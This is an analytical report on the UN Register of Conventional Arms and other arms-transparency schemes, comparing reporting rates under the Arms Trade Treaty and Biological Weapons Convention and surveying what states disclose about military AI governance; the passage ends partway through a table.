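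One consultation concerned a clerical error. Cameroon reported importing six Impala ground-attack aircraft from South Africa in 1997, while South Africa reported exporting two. Chalmers and Greene (1999) report in *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* that South Africa checked its figures, found the mistake and sent the UN a correction. They add that information exchanges based on the Register gave members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of arms-exporting states, a basis for consulting one another, but they do not name a sale that the members discussed or stopped.

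No government appears to have said publicly that a return changed its view of a neighbour, but this is weak evidence that none did, because governments usually keep their threat assessments secret. Still, the returns are a poor basis for such assessments. In the Register's early years Greece reported importing 897 tanks and Turkey 966, the largest tank transfers that any state had reported by 2003. Wezeman compared these figures with published estimates of the two armies' holdings. Between 1991 and 1996 the Greek tank fleet shrank from 1,879 to 1,735, because the imports replaced older tanks, and the Turkish fleet grew by about 500. A Greek planner who relied on Turkey's returns would have thought the Turkish fleet had grown about twice as much as it had.

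There also seems to be no published case of a government limiting a purchase because of a return. The war that led to the Register suggests why. Iraq's suppliers in the 1980s knew what they were selling. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait thought the weapons made the region more stable by helping Iraq counter revolutionary Iran, and even paid for some of the shipments. At the time, they would not have objected to anything in a return listing Iraq's new tanks.

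Governments can support the Register without citing a destabilizing accumulation of weapons that it helped anyone to identify. Konstantin Vorontsov, an arms control official in Russia's foreign ministry, cited none when he endorsed the Register in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 24 October (Vorontsov, 2025, *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). He complained that parties to the Arms Trade Treaty were supplying military goods to war zones, but did not cite the returns in which several of them list such deliveries.

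Vorontsov was also wary of widening the Register's scope because the Register had been used in arms embargoes. That use has affected behaviour, but through the Register's definitions of weapons rather than through anything a state has reported.

### China's withdrawal over Taiwan

The best-documented effect of a return on relations between two states is a dispute between China and the United States. China filed returns every year from 1993 to 1997. From 1996 the United States included in its returns its arms deliveries to Taiwan, which China considers one of its provinces. According to *Developing the UN Register* (Chalmers and Greene, 1997), China protested in 1997 that these deliveries were neither legitimate nor transfers between sovereign states, and asked the UN to delete them from future reports.

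A footnote to the next American return listed 30 tanks, 60 F-16 fighters, nine attack helicopters and 248 missiles for Taiwan. The UN published the return as received, with a note that the names used implied no opinion on the legal status of any territory. China had filed nothing that year, and in early November 1998 it announced that it would not take part until the United States stopped listing Taiwan. The Chinese delegate Li Changhe argued that listing Taiwan violated China's sovereignty and had "politicised" the Register, as Deen reported in *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan* (1998).

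China was still reporting in 1997. Its last return before the break covered transfers in 1996 and its first afterwards seems to have covered 2006, which leaves a gap of nine years, 1997–2005. China Daily's *Major step in military opening* (2007) instead puts the suspension in 1996, when the American listings began.

The United States tried describing the buyer as "the Chinese province of Taiwan", but China did not resume reporting, and Wezeman wondered in 2003 whether Taiwan was the only reason. In early September 2007 China announced that it would report again. In *UN Register of Conventional Arms* (2011), the Chinese Foreign Ministry explains that the other state had stopped its "erroneous practice". Boese's *Global Arms Exports Soar in 2007* (2008) leaves Taiwan out of its count of American exports for 2007, which fits this explanation but does not show when or why the United States changed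 its returns. The timing suggests that Taiwan was the main reason. But China presented its decision as one of two steps towards military transparency, so a broader change of policy may also have contributed.

China's complaint was about Taiwan's status, not the weapons, and the United States could resolve it by no longer reporting its sales to Taiwan, without ending them. By SIPRI's estimate, France delivered 24 Mirage fighters and three frigates to Taiwan in 1997, and sales to Taiwan made up 62 per cent of its arms exports that year. France left them out of its return, and China protested only against the American return. Elsewhere China has objected to the sales themselves. In 1992 it refused to attend talks on arms sales to the Middle East after the United States decided to sell Taiwan 150 F-16s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms*. In July 2024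 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over continuing sales, as the Deccan Herald reported in *China suspends arms control talks with US*.

The settlement left Taiwan's arms imports out of the Register. Taiwan was the world's largest arms importer in 1997, and a war over it was one of the more likely major conflicts, so its imports were the kind of information the founders had wanted governments to share. Chalmers and Greene had recommended much the same arrangement in 1999. They thought exporters should report sales to Taiwan to their own parliaments and to other exporting states, but should keep China in the Register if forced to choose. This seems right, because American sales to Taiwan were well known anyway, whereas China published little about its exports. China's return for 2007 listed 120 weapons for nine countries, five of them in Africa.

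Chalmers and Greene also feared that a long Chinese absence would threaten the Register's legitimacy and encourage other unhappy governments to undermine it. Other governments did not leave in large numbers, and participation peaked while China was still absent. Iran may be an exception, since it stopped reporting after submitting its report for 1998. China was one of Iran's main arms suppliers, and Iran's earlier reports had always exactly matched what its suppliers had already reported.

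Most Arab governments refuse to report to the Register because it does not cover nuclear weapons, which they suspect Israel of having. In 1997 the expert group was close to lowering the thresholds for artillery, warships and missiles, but Egypt, which had not filed a return since the Register's first year, blocked the change unless the Register also covered weapons of mass destruction. Wezeman doubted that countries such as Saudi Arabia and Syria would report even if the Register covered these weapons.

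### The proposed South East Asian register

In the mid-1990s South East Asia looked like a good place for arms reports to lead to talks. Gill and Mak pointed out that the region was small, had modest arsenals and had almost 30 years of diplomatic cooperation through the Association of South-East Asian Nations (ASEAN). Its governments were also buying a lot of weapons, which gave them something to discuss. By 1997 all the established ASEAN members were reporting to the Register.

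Researchers and officials considered whether South East Asia should have its own register. The UN form suited the region badly, because governments there worried most about the sea, and the form counts an aircraft carrier and a small attack craft as one warship each. But the contributors to Gill and Mak's book, most of whom had met at a workshop in Kuala Lumpur in October 1995, tended to think it was too early for a formal regional register and preferred looser steps, such as publishing defence white papers. Critics in the region replied that South East Asia was already stable and that a scheme designed elsewhere would not fit it.

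No regional register followed, but governments discussed the Register in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that also includes outside powers. Chalmers and Greene counted this as a success because the discussions made reporting a symbol of commitment to the region and put pressure on other members to take part. States were under pressure to report their purchases, but not to explain or reduce them. In their returns for 1997, Thailand listed 101 tanks, 26 combat aircraft and a helicopter carrier, and Indonesia listed 61 armoured vehicles from three countries. Chalmers and Greene describe these imports but do not mention any neighbour asking about them.

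Governments that relied on these returns would probably have complained when reporting in the region collapsed, but the officials SIPRI interviewed in 2023 talked mostly about deadlines and staff. Apart from clashes on the Thai-Cambodian border, the region's states stayed at peace with one another whether reporting was common or rare.

### The method Argentina and Chile share

Argentina and Chile are often cited as evidence that openness about military budgets builds trust. They nearly went to war in 1978 over islands at the southern tip of the continent, and later adopted a common method for measuring defence spending. Argentina's defence minister, Nilda Garré, recommended the method to other governments at a regional conference in November 2010. MercoPress (2010) quotes her as saying the two countries had applied it "satisfactorily" since the dispute.

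But the method came more than 20 years after the crisis. The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) worked on it from late 1999 to August 2001. By then Argentina and Chile had settled the island dispute in a 1984 treaty and resolved most of their other border disputes during the 1990s. According to ECLAC's *A common standardized methodology for the measurement of defence spending* (2001), both governments requested and paid for the study. Each had published a general account of its defence policy, Chile in 1997 and Argentina in 1999, and ECLAC acknowledged that these documents were important to the project.

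This chronology suggests that the two governments adopted the method because they already trusted each other. Governments that still expected to fight each other are unlikely to have hired the same outside body to compare their budgets. The method may have helped to preserve that trust, because a shared definition gave them one less thing to argue about. It also gave each government a known counterpart to ask about a surprising figure, which the UN's expenditure report does not. But Garré claimed only that the method worked, not that either country had changed a budget or cancelled a purchase because of it.

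Attempts to extend the method to countries that trusted each other less went slowly. ECLAC's *Methodology for the comparison of military expenditures* took the 2001 study as the starting point for a region-wide scheme. In May 2011 the defence ministers of the Union of South American Nations (Unasur), a bloc of 12 states, agreed to continue work on a common method, as MercoPress reported in *Unasur defence council working on methodology to compare military expenditure* (2011). Half of Unasur's members suspended their participation in 2018, and the bloc collapsed.

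Latin America still had some need for reassurance when participation in the Register collapsed across the region. A SIPRI study published in January 2012, shortly before the collapse, noted fears that rising military spending and large arms purchases would affect stability, even though relations between Latin American states were generally good.

### Rivals that both reported and still fought

When Chalmers and Greene reviewed the Register in March 1999, India and Pakistan had both reported every year. Two months later the two countries' armies were fighting around Kargil, in Kashmir. The returns were always unlikely to prevent the fighting. India did not state the types of weapons it imported, and Wezeman notes that it made most of its major weapons at home, so its returns left out much of what Pakistan might have feared. The fighting began after Pakistani troops secretly crossed the line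 dividing Kashmir, and had little to do with either side misjudging the size of the other's arsenal.

Russia and Georgia both filed returns for 2007 and went to war in August 2008. Georgia reported importing 10,000 rockets from Bulgaria, but Bulgaria did not report exporting any to Georgia. Returns were due by 31 May 2008, and Georgia may have filed late, so Russian officials would have had little time, if any, to read its return before the war. If they did read it, the rocket imports probably did not reassure them.

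Armenia and Azerbaijan disclosed more than most states, but they still fought another war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. By 1997, three years after a ceasefire in their earlier war there, both had given the UN details of the weapons they held as well as those they imported.

These cases show that reporting is not enough to keep the peace. It may still have had some effect, because nobody knows whether the wars would have started sooner or been worse without the returns. Looking only at wars also leaves out countries that reported and stayed at peace. Greece and Turkey both reported large tank imports and did not go to war, but that is no evidence that the returns restrained them.

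### Why the effect is hard to measure

The main assessments of the Register rely on counts, examples and judgement, and none of them isolates the effect of reporting. A statistical study could in principle provide better evidence than a handful of cases. Gill and Mak wrote in 1997 that the link between transparency and security needed considerably more theoretical and empirical work. For 2026–27, the UN Secretary-General has asked the advisory board on disarmament matters for a strategic reflection on confidence-building measures, according to UNIDIR (2026).

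Because states choose whether to report, those that do may already be more peaceful. Wezeman observed in 2003 that many reporting states were in Europe, the Pacific and the Caribbean, where wars between states were unlikely anyway.

Wars are also too rare. Suppose that a pair of hostile neighbours has a 1 per cent chance of fighting in any year, and that reporting by both would halve it to 0.5 per cent. A researcher compares pairs that report with pairs that do not, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The standard formula for the number of observations needed in each group is:

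n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, n is about 4,700, so the study needs about 9,300 observations in total, each covering one pair of rivals for one year. Following a hundred pairs for 33 years, roughly the life of the Register, would provide only 3,300. If reporting reduced the risk by a fifth instead of a half, the study would need about 70,000. These risks are invented, but the example shows that even a large benefit could go undetected.

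Arms purchases are more common than wars, and SIPRI estimates arms imports for every country each year. But one large order can dominate a small country's imports for a decade, and weapons often arrive years after the government decides to buy them. A researcher would struggle to connect a purchase with a return that might have influenced it.

The returns do not solve this problem. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, judged the information in the multilateral reporting instruments insufficient for a full assessment of regional or global armament developments. A researcher would therefore have to measure build-ups from other public sources, and where those sources are good enough for a study, the returns themselves probably have little effect for it to detect.

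Even a careful study of China's absence from the Register after 1998 would probably reveal little about the value of reporting. China left over Taiwan's status and not because it had something new to hide, so if its returns had reassured its neighbours, they should have become more worried once the returns stopped. But the neighbours probably lost little information, because Russia, China's main foreign supplier, reported to the Register in both 1998 and 2008, and its returns covered its sales to China.

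### Benefits inside the reporting states

The Register's defenders have a stronger case on its domestic effects. Malcolm Chalmers and Owen Greene, who studied the Register at the University of Bradford, argue that it made governments keep better records. Before it existed, even some major developed exporters did not compile figures on their own annual arms transfers. Better records are a gain even if no foreign official reads the return, because a government can hardly restrain exports it does not know about.

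The Register also gave researchers new data. In the mid-1990s it listed more than 50 transactions a year that were missing from SIPRI's yearbook. Many involved tanks, artillery and armoured vehicles, which are harder to track from outside than ships or aircraft.

The UN published these figures, so parliaments and journalists could use them, whereas members of the OSCE and the Wassenaar Arrangement exchanged theirs in confidence. Chalmers and Greene say the returns helped legislators and civilian officials in several countries press for more disclosure about military purchases.

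The Register's data seem to have become public partly by accident. There is no explicit statement in the 1991 resolution that the public should see the data. When Wezeman went to read the first returns at the UN in 1993, officials let him take notes but not photocopies. Soon afterwards the UN decided to release the Secretary-General's report containing the data, and Wezeman could not establish why.

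Governments became more open within the Register. The number of states that reported transfers without naming the types of weapon fell from 13 in the first year to four in the sixth. In 1996 France began naming the types it exported, followed by Britain in 1997 and the United States in 1998, a year after Chalmers and Greene had criticised it as the only Western state that did not. They attribute the greater openness to states following each other's example, the expectations of legislatures and the public, and the spread of democracy. This change in how states report, rather than in what they buy, is the clearest change in behaviour that anyone has linked to the Register.

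The evidence for wider domestic effects is thinner. Chalmers and Greene list the regions where the data proved important to public accountability, but they do not describe a parliamentary debate, a new law or a cancelled sale. They were sympathetic observers, who had worked with Japan's foreign ministry to organise a workshop for the 1997 expert group. In 1997 they expected parliaments and campaign groups to resist any government that tried to stop publishing its figures. The later fall in participation suggests that in many countries nobody resisted, or that resistance failed.

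In a SIPRI commentary, researchers Pieter and Siemon Wezeman set a stricter test, arguing that military transparency is "merely a futile exercise in public relations" unless a range of people can take part in informed decisions on defence. By that standard, the same return could be valuable in a country whose parliament questions arms purchases but worthless where nobody outside the armed forces may discuss them.

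The Register's most lasting influence may be on later agreements. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in 2013, took over the Register's seven categories and lets parties reuse their Register data in their treaty reports. According to the treaty's secretariat, three of the 70 treaty reports for 2025 used the Register's own form. The Register's designers had drawn the categories partly from the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set binding limits on tanks, artillery and other major weapons.

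## Reporting rates under two treaties that use similar forms

If states neglect the Register because it is voluntary, they should report more reliably when a treaty obliges them to. The Arms Trade Treaty is a fairly direct test because it uses the Register's categories but makes annual reports compulsory. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, offers a second comparison. Its parties exchange yearly reports on matters such as laboratories and vaccine plants. They have no clear legal duty to do so, but the exchange is part of a treaty that nearly every state has joined.

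### Compulsory reports under the Arms Trade Treaty

The treaty requires each party to report its arms exports and imports by 31 May every year. Of the 118 parties, 115 had to report for 2025, and 70 of them (61 per cent) had done so by late August 2026, according to Nijs. The table shows the share that had filed by the parties' first annual conference after each deadline and by August 2026. Nijs gives no conference figure for 2019.

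| Transfers in | Reports due | Filed by first conference | Filed by August 2026 | Share of reports not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2016 | 75 | 63% | 79% | 12% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 75% | 15% |
| 2018 | 92 | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| 2019 | 97 | – | 77% | 29% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2021 | 110 | 57% | 73% | 34% |
| 2022 | 110 | 58% | 73% | 33% |
| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 72% | 30% |
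| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

In the August 2026 figures, the reporting rate falls from 87 per cent for 2015 to 61 per cent for 2025, but governments have had ten years to send in their 2015 reports and only three months since the deadline for 2025. Measured at the first conference after each deadline, the rate fell steeply for two years and has since moved between 54 and 64 per cent, with the two latest years the highest since 2016. The rates for 2015–23 later rose by between 15 and 21 percentage points. A similar gain would eventually take 2025 to at least 76 per cent, though 2024 has gained only five points in its first year. The ATT Monitor, a research project that tracks compliance with the treaty, used an earlier cut-off and put 2024 at 68 per cent, according to Control Arms' *Agenda Item 6* (2026), a statement to the treaty's conference.

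The average reporting rate also falls as the treaty gains members. The treaty's secretariat calculated in March 2026 that the rate for 2024 would have been 83 per cent, not 68, if it covered only the 61 parties that owed a report for 2015 (ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, *Working Group on Transparency and Reporting Chair's Report to CSP12*, 2026). About 51 of those 61 parties had therefore reported, compared with about 26 of the 52 that joined later. The secretariat pointed out that many newer parties have no established system for controlling arms transfers.

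A party can evidently ignore the duty to report for years. Stohl and Bramlett (2025), in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting*, found that 23 of the 113 parties due to report had never done so by October 2025. Guinea and Grenada each owed ten reports. Seventeen of the 23 were among the UN's least developed countries or small island developing states, which suggests that limited capacity was a large part of the problem. Some such states do eventually start reporting. The Bahamas and Guyana filed their first reports in 2025, nine years after they were first due, and the Central African Republic and Togo followed in 2026. Even regular reporters are often late, and in no year have more than half of the reports due arrived on time.

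The treaty also requires an initial report, in which a new party describes its laws and procedures for controlling arms transfers. This resembles a report on military AI governance more than a yearly count of weapons does. Of the 116 parties that owed an initial report by August 2026, 94 (81 per cent) had filed one, but only eight had ever updated theirs. More than half of the initial reports are over nine years old, according to the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), a transcript of a press briefing. Under the treaty, parties are supposed to update their reports when they adopt new measures, and more than eight have probably adopted some in the past decade.

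### Reports that the public cannot read

The treaty says that reports "shall be made available, and distributed to States Parties". In practice, parties can keep their reports private, so that only other parties can read them. The share of private reports rose from 8 per cent for 2015 to 35 per cent for 2020, and has since stayed at 30 per cent or slightly above.

Multiplying these shares by the number of reports gives about 49 to 57 public reports each year since 2015, while the number of parties due to report almost doubled. Most of the growth in reporting has therefore been in reports that are not public.

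This is roughly what one would expect when states must report but may do so privately. A government that dislikes publicity can stay out of a voluntary public scheme, but if it has joined the treaty, a private report lets it comply without publicity. China reported publicly when it returned to the Register for 2017, but all its treaty reports have been private. New members explain only part of the private reporting. Of the 22 parties that filed privately for 2024, Stohl and Bramlett count ten that had never filed publicly and eight that had switched from public to private reporting. A few have moved towards public reporting. Finland reported privately for 2022, published its exports but not its imports for 2023, and published both for 2024.

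States also report selectively when they have a legal duty to report. The treaty lets parties leave out commercially sensitive or national security information, and 15 of the 50 parties with public reports for 2024 indicated that they had done so. The Netherlands listed F-16s and an air-defence system for Ukraine but withheld the quantities.

The ATT Monitor calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if it is public, separates types of weapon, names the other country, makes clear whether the figures are for licences or actual transfers, and gives numbers or values. For 2024, 26 parties (23 per cent) met this standard, the lowest share yet, down from almost half for 2015. Private reports fail automatically, which explains part of the fall, but about half of the public reports for 2024 also failed. However, Control Arms noted that more parties than in the previous year had separated weapon types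 and distinguished licences from transfers.

### Returns under the Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC has no system for verifying compliance. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange information each year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" about their work in biology. The returns, due by 15 April, now consist of six forms covering high-security and other relevant laboratories along with biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, scientific publications, national laws, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine factories. A cover page lets a state declare that it has nothing to report, or nothing new, on any form.

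The parties originally described the exchange as "politically binding", meaning that their commitment was political, not legal. They still disagree about whether this obliges them to file or only encourages them to, according to *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues based on interviews with 53 experts.

In 1987, only 17 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), or 16 per cent, filed confidence-building returns. The number rose to 52 in 1996 and then fell to 35, or 23 per cent, in 2003, according to the yearly figures in *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes 2023). It has since grown fairly steadily, reaching a record 113 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Championing disarmament*. That was about 60 per cent of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 returns had arrived for the year, and the BWC's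 support unit expected a new record.

The BWC's lowest reporting rate since 1990 was therefore 23 per cent, the same as the Register's lowest. But the BWC's rate fell to that level when more than 100 states a year were reporting to the Register, and it was 48 per cent when the Register's rate was at its lowest. A general loss of interest in transparency cannot explain both records.

These totals are slightly uncertain, like those of the UN instruments. In December 2023, Feakes counted 100 returns for that year. Shearer and colleagues counted 104, the United Nations 105, and CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) 106. Late returns probably explain most of the differences. Duplicates may explain some, because Belgium and the United States each filed a public and a restricted version, and Canada and Tajikistan filed in two languages.

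Most BWC returns are closed to the public. Daniel Feakes, who heads the support unit, told the parties in August 2025 that 65 per cent of that year's returns so far were available only to other parties, according to the UN transcript of the meeting, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group on the Strengthening of the* (2025). In 2023, only 31 of the 104 returns that Shearer and colleagues counted were public.

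### What the BWC's record numbers include

States have submitted more returns, but the quality has not necessarily improved. Feakes reported in 2023 that some states sent a general statement without the forms, while others used outdated forms or sent only new information. Some cover pages did not match the attached forms. The support unit has no mandate to assess whether the contents are valid, so it can point out these patterns but cannot ask a government to justify its return.

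Shearer and colleagues judge that the returns have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. They blame low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, restricted access and a lack of analysis. They also find it unclear how much governments use the data. The experts they interviewed came from only 24 countries and included many diplomats who work on the convention, so the sample probably overrepresented people who take the returns seriously.

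At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit polled about 60 national officials responsible for the convention on whether they looked at other states' returns. Seven per cent did so regularly, 34 per cent sometimes, 30 per cent hardly ever and 29 per cent never. Feakes cautioned, according to the United Nations transcript, that the group was not accurately representative, but these are the officials one would most expect to read the returns. A return that is closed to the public and that foreign officials don't open can hardly reassure anyone. The officials may want something better, since 77 per cent saw value in discussing the returns collectively.

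Attempts to raise participation can also lower the quality of returns. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a new participant files only the forms for which it already has data. This makes a first return easier, but it counts in the official total like any other. CBW Events describes the same trade-off in simplifying the forms, since easier forms may collect less useful information and more demanding ones may attract fewer returns.

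### The four schemes compared

| Scheme | Duty to report | Latest participation rate | Publication | Official verification | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | None; General Assembly request | 39% of UN members for 2024 | All returns | None | Fell from 66% for 2001 to 23% for 2016, then partly recovered |
| Expenditure report | None; General Assembly request | 34% of UN members in 2025 | All returns | None | Higher in 2025 than in 2022, with a dip in 2024 |
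| Arms Trade Treaty | Legal duty for parties | 69% of parties due for 2024 | About 70% of reports | None | Roughly level since 2017, comparing first-conference rates |
| BWC returns | Political commitment | About 60% of parties in 2024 | About 35% of returns | None | Rising since 2003 |

The treaties have much higher participation rates, but the UN instruments produce more public reports. The Register had 72 public returns for 2025 and the expenditure report had 66 filed that year, compared with about 49 public reports under the Arms Trade Treaty and about 36 public returns under the Biological Weapons Convention by August 2025. The treaties let states report privately, so they receive reports from some states that will not publish and therefore do not report to the UN instruments.

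The Middle East shows how much a state's willingness to report can depend on the scheme. By September 2025, 12 of the 19 BWC parties in the Middle East and North Africa had filed that year's returns, among them Iran, Iraq, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). For 2017, the Register had one return from the whole Middle East. Officials in the region are evidently able to complete such forms, and their governments will report to foreigners on some subjects despite regional tension. The option to restrict access to a BWC return may help, and laboratories and disease outbreaks may also seem less sensitive than missiles.

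### Legal duty

The reporting rate for 2024 was 69 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty and 39 per cent for the Register. This gap overstates the effect of making reporting a legal duty. Governments that chose to join the treaty were presumably already more willing to report, and the United States, Russia and India have not joined. The treaty received 78 reports for 2024 and the Register received 76, so the treaty's rate is higher mainly because it has fewer members.

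Even these numbers are not independent, since many governments use the tick-box to submit their treaty reports to the Register as well. A better test would compare the same governments' reporting before and after they joined the treaty.

This selection problem is smaller for the BWC, which has 190 parties, almost as many as the UN has members. About 60 per cent of them report without a clear legal duty to do so, which suggests that a voluntary exchange could achieve a higher reporting rate than the Register's. Legal duty may still matter to governments that take treaty obligations seriously. Of the 53 parties that had reported to the Arms Trade Treaty for 2015, 49 had also reported for 2023, but these were the treaty's earliest and probably keenest members.

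### Regular meetings

Both treaties bring their parties together every year, so a government that has not reported has to face the others. The Register has no similar meetings. The UN's programme of action on small arms, a political agreement and not a treaty, also has regular meetings. According to the United Nations, 52 per cent of UN members reported on how they were implementing it, which is also well above the Register's rate.

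However, discussing reporting does not seem to be enough to increase it much. In 2012 and 2013, the BWC's parties discussed at their meetings how to increase participation in the returns. They submitted 69 returns in 2011, 69 in 2012, 65 in 2013 and 72 in 2014. At the Arms Trade Treaty's working group on reporting in March 2026, the chair asked delegations what they were doing to promote reporting. They expressed support for existing work, but none reported or proposed a specific initiative. By then, only 20 parties had answered the secretariat's survey about its online tools.

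The BWC's meetings do not always run smoothly either. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that in December 2025 the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and ended a planned three-day meeting on the first day. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* also describes procedural deadlock in the working group that was supposed to strengthen the convention. The record number of returns came before this breakdown, so we cannot tell from it whether reporting would survive a longer one. But the returns had support across political divides. In August 2025 both Russia and the United States praised them, though Russia complained that they did not cover military biological work that states carry out abroad.

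### Help from a secretariat

The best evidence that practical support helps comes from the BWC. Its support unit, set up in 2006, had only three staff until the parties decided in 2022 to add a fourth. Since 2022 it has held 55 training activities on the returns, with 1,888 participants from 145 parties. It also offers a guide in all six official UN languages, an online course and feedback to governments that ask for it. Feakes attributed the recent growth largely to this outreach, along with greater interest among governments.

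The timing broadly fits, since the annual number of returns rose by 13 between 2015 and 2020 and by 27 between 2020 and 2024, when training expanded. But the longer recovery began in 2004, two years before the unit existed. The Covid-19 pandemic may also have made governments more interested in biological risks. The unit has a stake in showing that its work succeeds, and its figures do not compare states that received training with states that did not.

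The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. At least 27 parties therefore filed for the first time, as many as the whole increase in the annual total between 2020 and 2024. The unit seems to have been good at getting governments to file their first return, which Feakes described as the hardest. The Register has much less room to grow this way, because most of the states now missing from it have reported before.

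The officials who prepare BWC returns face many of the difficulties that their counterparts in South East Asia described to SIPRI. In the 2024 poll, 42 per cent had worked on the returns for only one or two years, and a third spent more than two weeks preparing one. Many countries gave them no legal authority to demand information from other ministries. Participation rose anyway, so staff turnover and short deadlines need not cause a collapse in reporting like the Register's, at least when somebody is available to train the next official.

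The Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat also provides guidance and training, with European Union funding, but participation there has grown much less. Its reports may be harder to compile because they require data from customs, the armed forces and licensing offices, and many of the treaty's newer members are still building the systems to produce these data.

The outreach needs money every year, and voluntary contributions pay for most of it. Feakes warned that the BWC's progress could reverse if those contributions stopped, and suggested that the parties might fund some of the outreach from their regular dues. Iran preferred to keep relying on voluntary funds.

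### The Advisory Board on stand-alone measures

The UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters offered a more general explanation, which appears in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). It found that stand-alone transparency measures tend to lose participants, but that measures linked to an agreement weaken when states abrogate it. The Board gave the fluctuating participation in the expenditure report as an example of the first problem. It thought that the Register had kept its value partly through its links with the Arms Trade Treaty.

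The record supports the Board only from 2012 onward. The next table compares average participation rates by decade. The Register figures come from Wezeman and colleagues, and the BWC figures are averages of the yearly rates in Feakes's slides.

| Period | Register, stand-alone | BWC returns, linked to a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–2001 | 54% | 32% |
| 2002–11 | 49% | 36% |
| 2012–21 | 28% | 44% |

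For 20 years the Register, the stand-alone scheme, had a higher reporting rate than the BWC. The Register's early rates included many nil returns, but the BWC also counts returns that declare nothing new. Being part of a treaty did not give the BWC's scheme high participation, and 2021 was the first year in which more than half of the treaty's parties filed. A broader framework may help a scheme recover, though, because it provides meetings, a budget and officials whose job is to chase missing returns. The Board similarly lists institutional support and training among the things that keep such measures useful.

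The danger of linking a transparency measure to an agreement is easier to confirm. Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe exchanged detailed yearly data on their tanks and artillery, but Russia stopped supplying its data after suspending its participation in 2007. The Register is not tied to a treaty in this way, which may be why it survived China's nine-year absence. But it increasingly relies on Arms Trade Treaty reports, which makes it more vulnerable to trouble in that treaty than it used to be.

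The Board's finding is the judgement of experienced people, based on briefings and discussion rather than a statistical comparison. Some of the briefers were UN officials who work on these instruments. The report is interim, with full recommendations due in June 2027.

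## What states already disclose about military AI

As of late 2026, there seems to be no standing international system for states to report on how they govern military AI. In July 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters was still listing what transparency measures for military AI "could include", according to the United Nations. Governments have so far disclosed their practices piecemeal, in strategy papers, summit declarations and one set of replies to the Secretary-General.

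The Register covers a small part of military AI. Its categories include armed drones, according to the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), but it counts a drone flown by a pilot on the ground the same way as one that picks its own targets. National strategy papers are closer in content to a governance report. The same UN document notes that more states are adopting them for military AI, but each government decides what its paper covers and when to update it.

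### Who replied to resolution 79/239

On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which states were already discussing elsewhere. UNODA sent the request on 12 February 2025. The Secretary-General's report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), reprints the replies that arrived by 11 April.

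Thirty-one states, about 16 per cent of the UN's members, replied in time, and the European Union sent its own views. When the Secretary-General asked a similar question about lethal autonomous weapons in 2024, 73 states answered. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) infer that states are better able to address autonomous weapons, or at least have more developed positions on them. This is plausible because governments have debated those weapons for more than a decade. The short deadline may also have reduced the number of replies. Governments had 58 days, less than the roughly three months that South East Asian officials considered too short for the Register, and 19 of the 31 replies are dated the day of the deadline.

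China, Russia, Germany and India replied, though of these four only Germany was on the UN's 2025 list of military expenditure returns. Britain, France, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Ukraine replied too. The United States did not reply by the cut-off, though UNODA accepted later replies for its website. Of the 31 states that replied, 15 were European, a smaller share than in the Register for 2017, and only one, Egypt, was African.

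Some governments that withhold their spending figures will still write to the UN about a sensitive military subject, probably because they can make a statement of views as general as they want.

### What the replies contain

The resolution asked states for their views, so they could comply without disclosing anything about their own forces. The replies are still a useful sample of what states volunteer when the UN lets them choose the content.

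All 31 states set out general principles, most often that international law applies to military AI and that humans must remain responsible for its use, though Iran called it premature to say that existing law applies in full. Six states named a defence AI policy they had already adopted: Britain, Japan, Norway, Russia, Singapore and Spain. Only France, Germany and South Korea described particular systems or uses in their own forces.

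The table covers 13 of the replies in the United Nations report. It includes the four largest military spenders that replied and the states that gave the most detail about themselves, so it makes the replies as a whole look more informative than they are.

| State | Defence AI policy | Review and testing | Systems or uses in its own forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Strategy, ethical principles and a 2024 directive on applying them | Existing legal processes extend to AI | None named |
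| China | None named | Calls for a testing and assessment system | None named |
| France | None named, but has a defence ethics committee | Repeat legal reviews; checks that depend on how critical the system is | Acoustic analysis, pilot training, deepfake detection and others |
| Germany | Follows NATO's principles | No procedure described | Data analysis for early detection of crises |
| India | Evaluation framework in development | No procedure described | None named |
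| Israel | None named | Says states should take steps such as legal reviews | None named |
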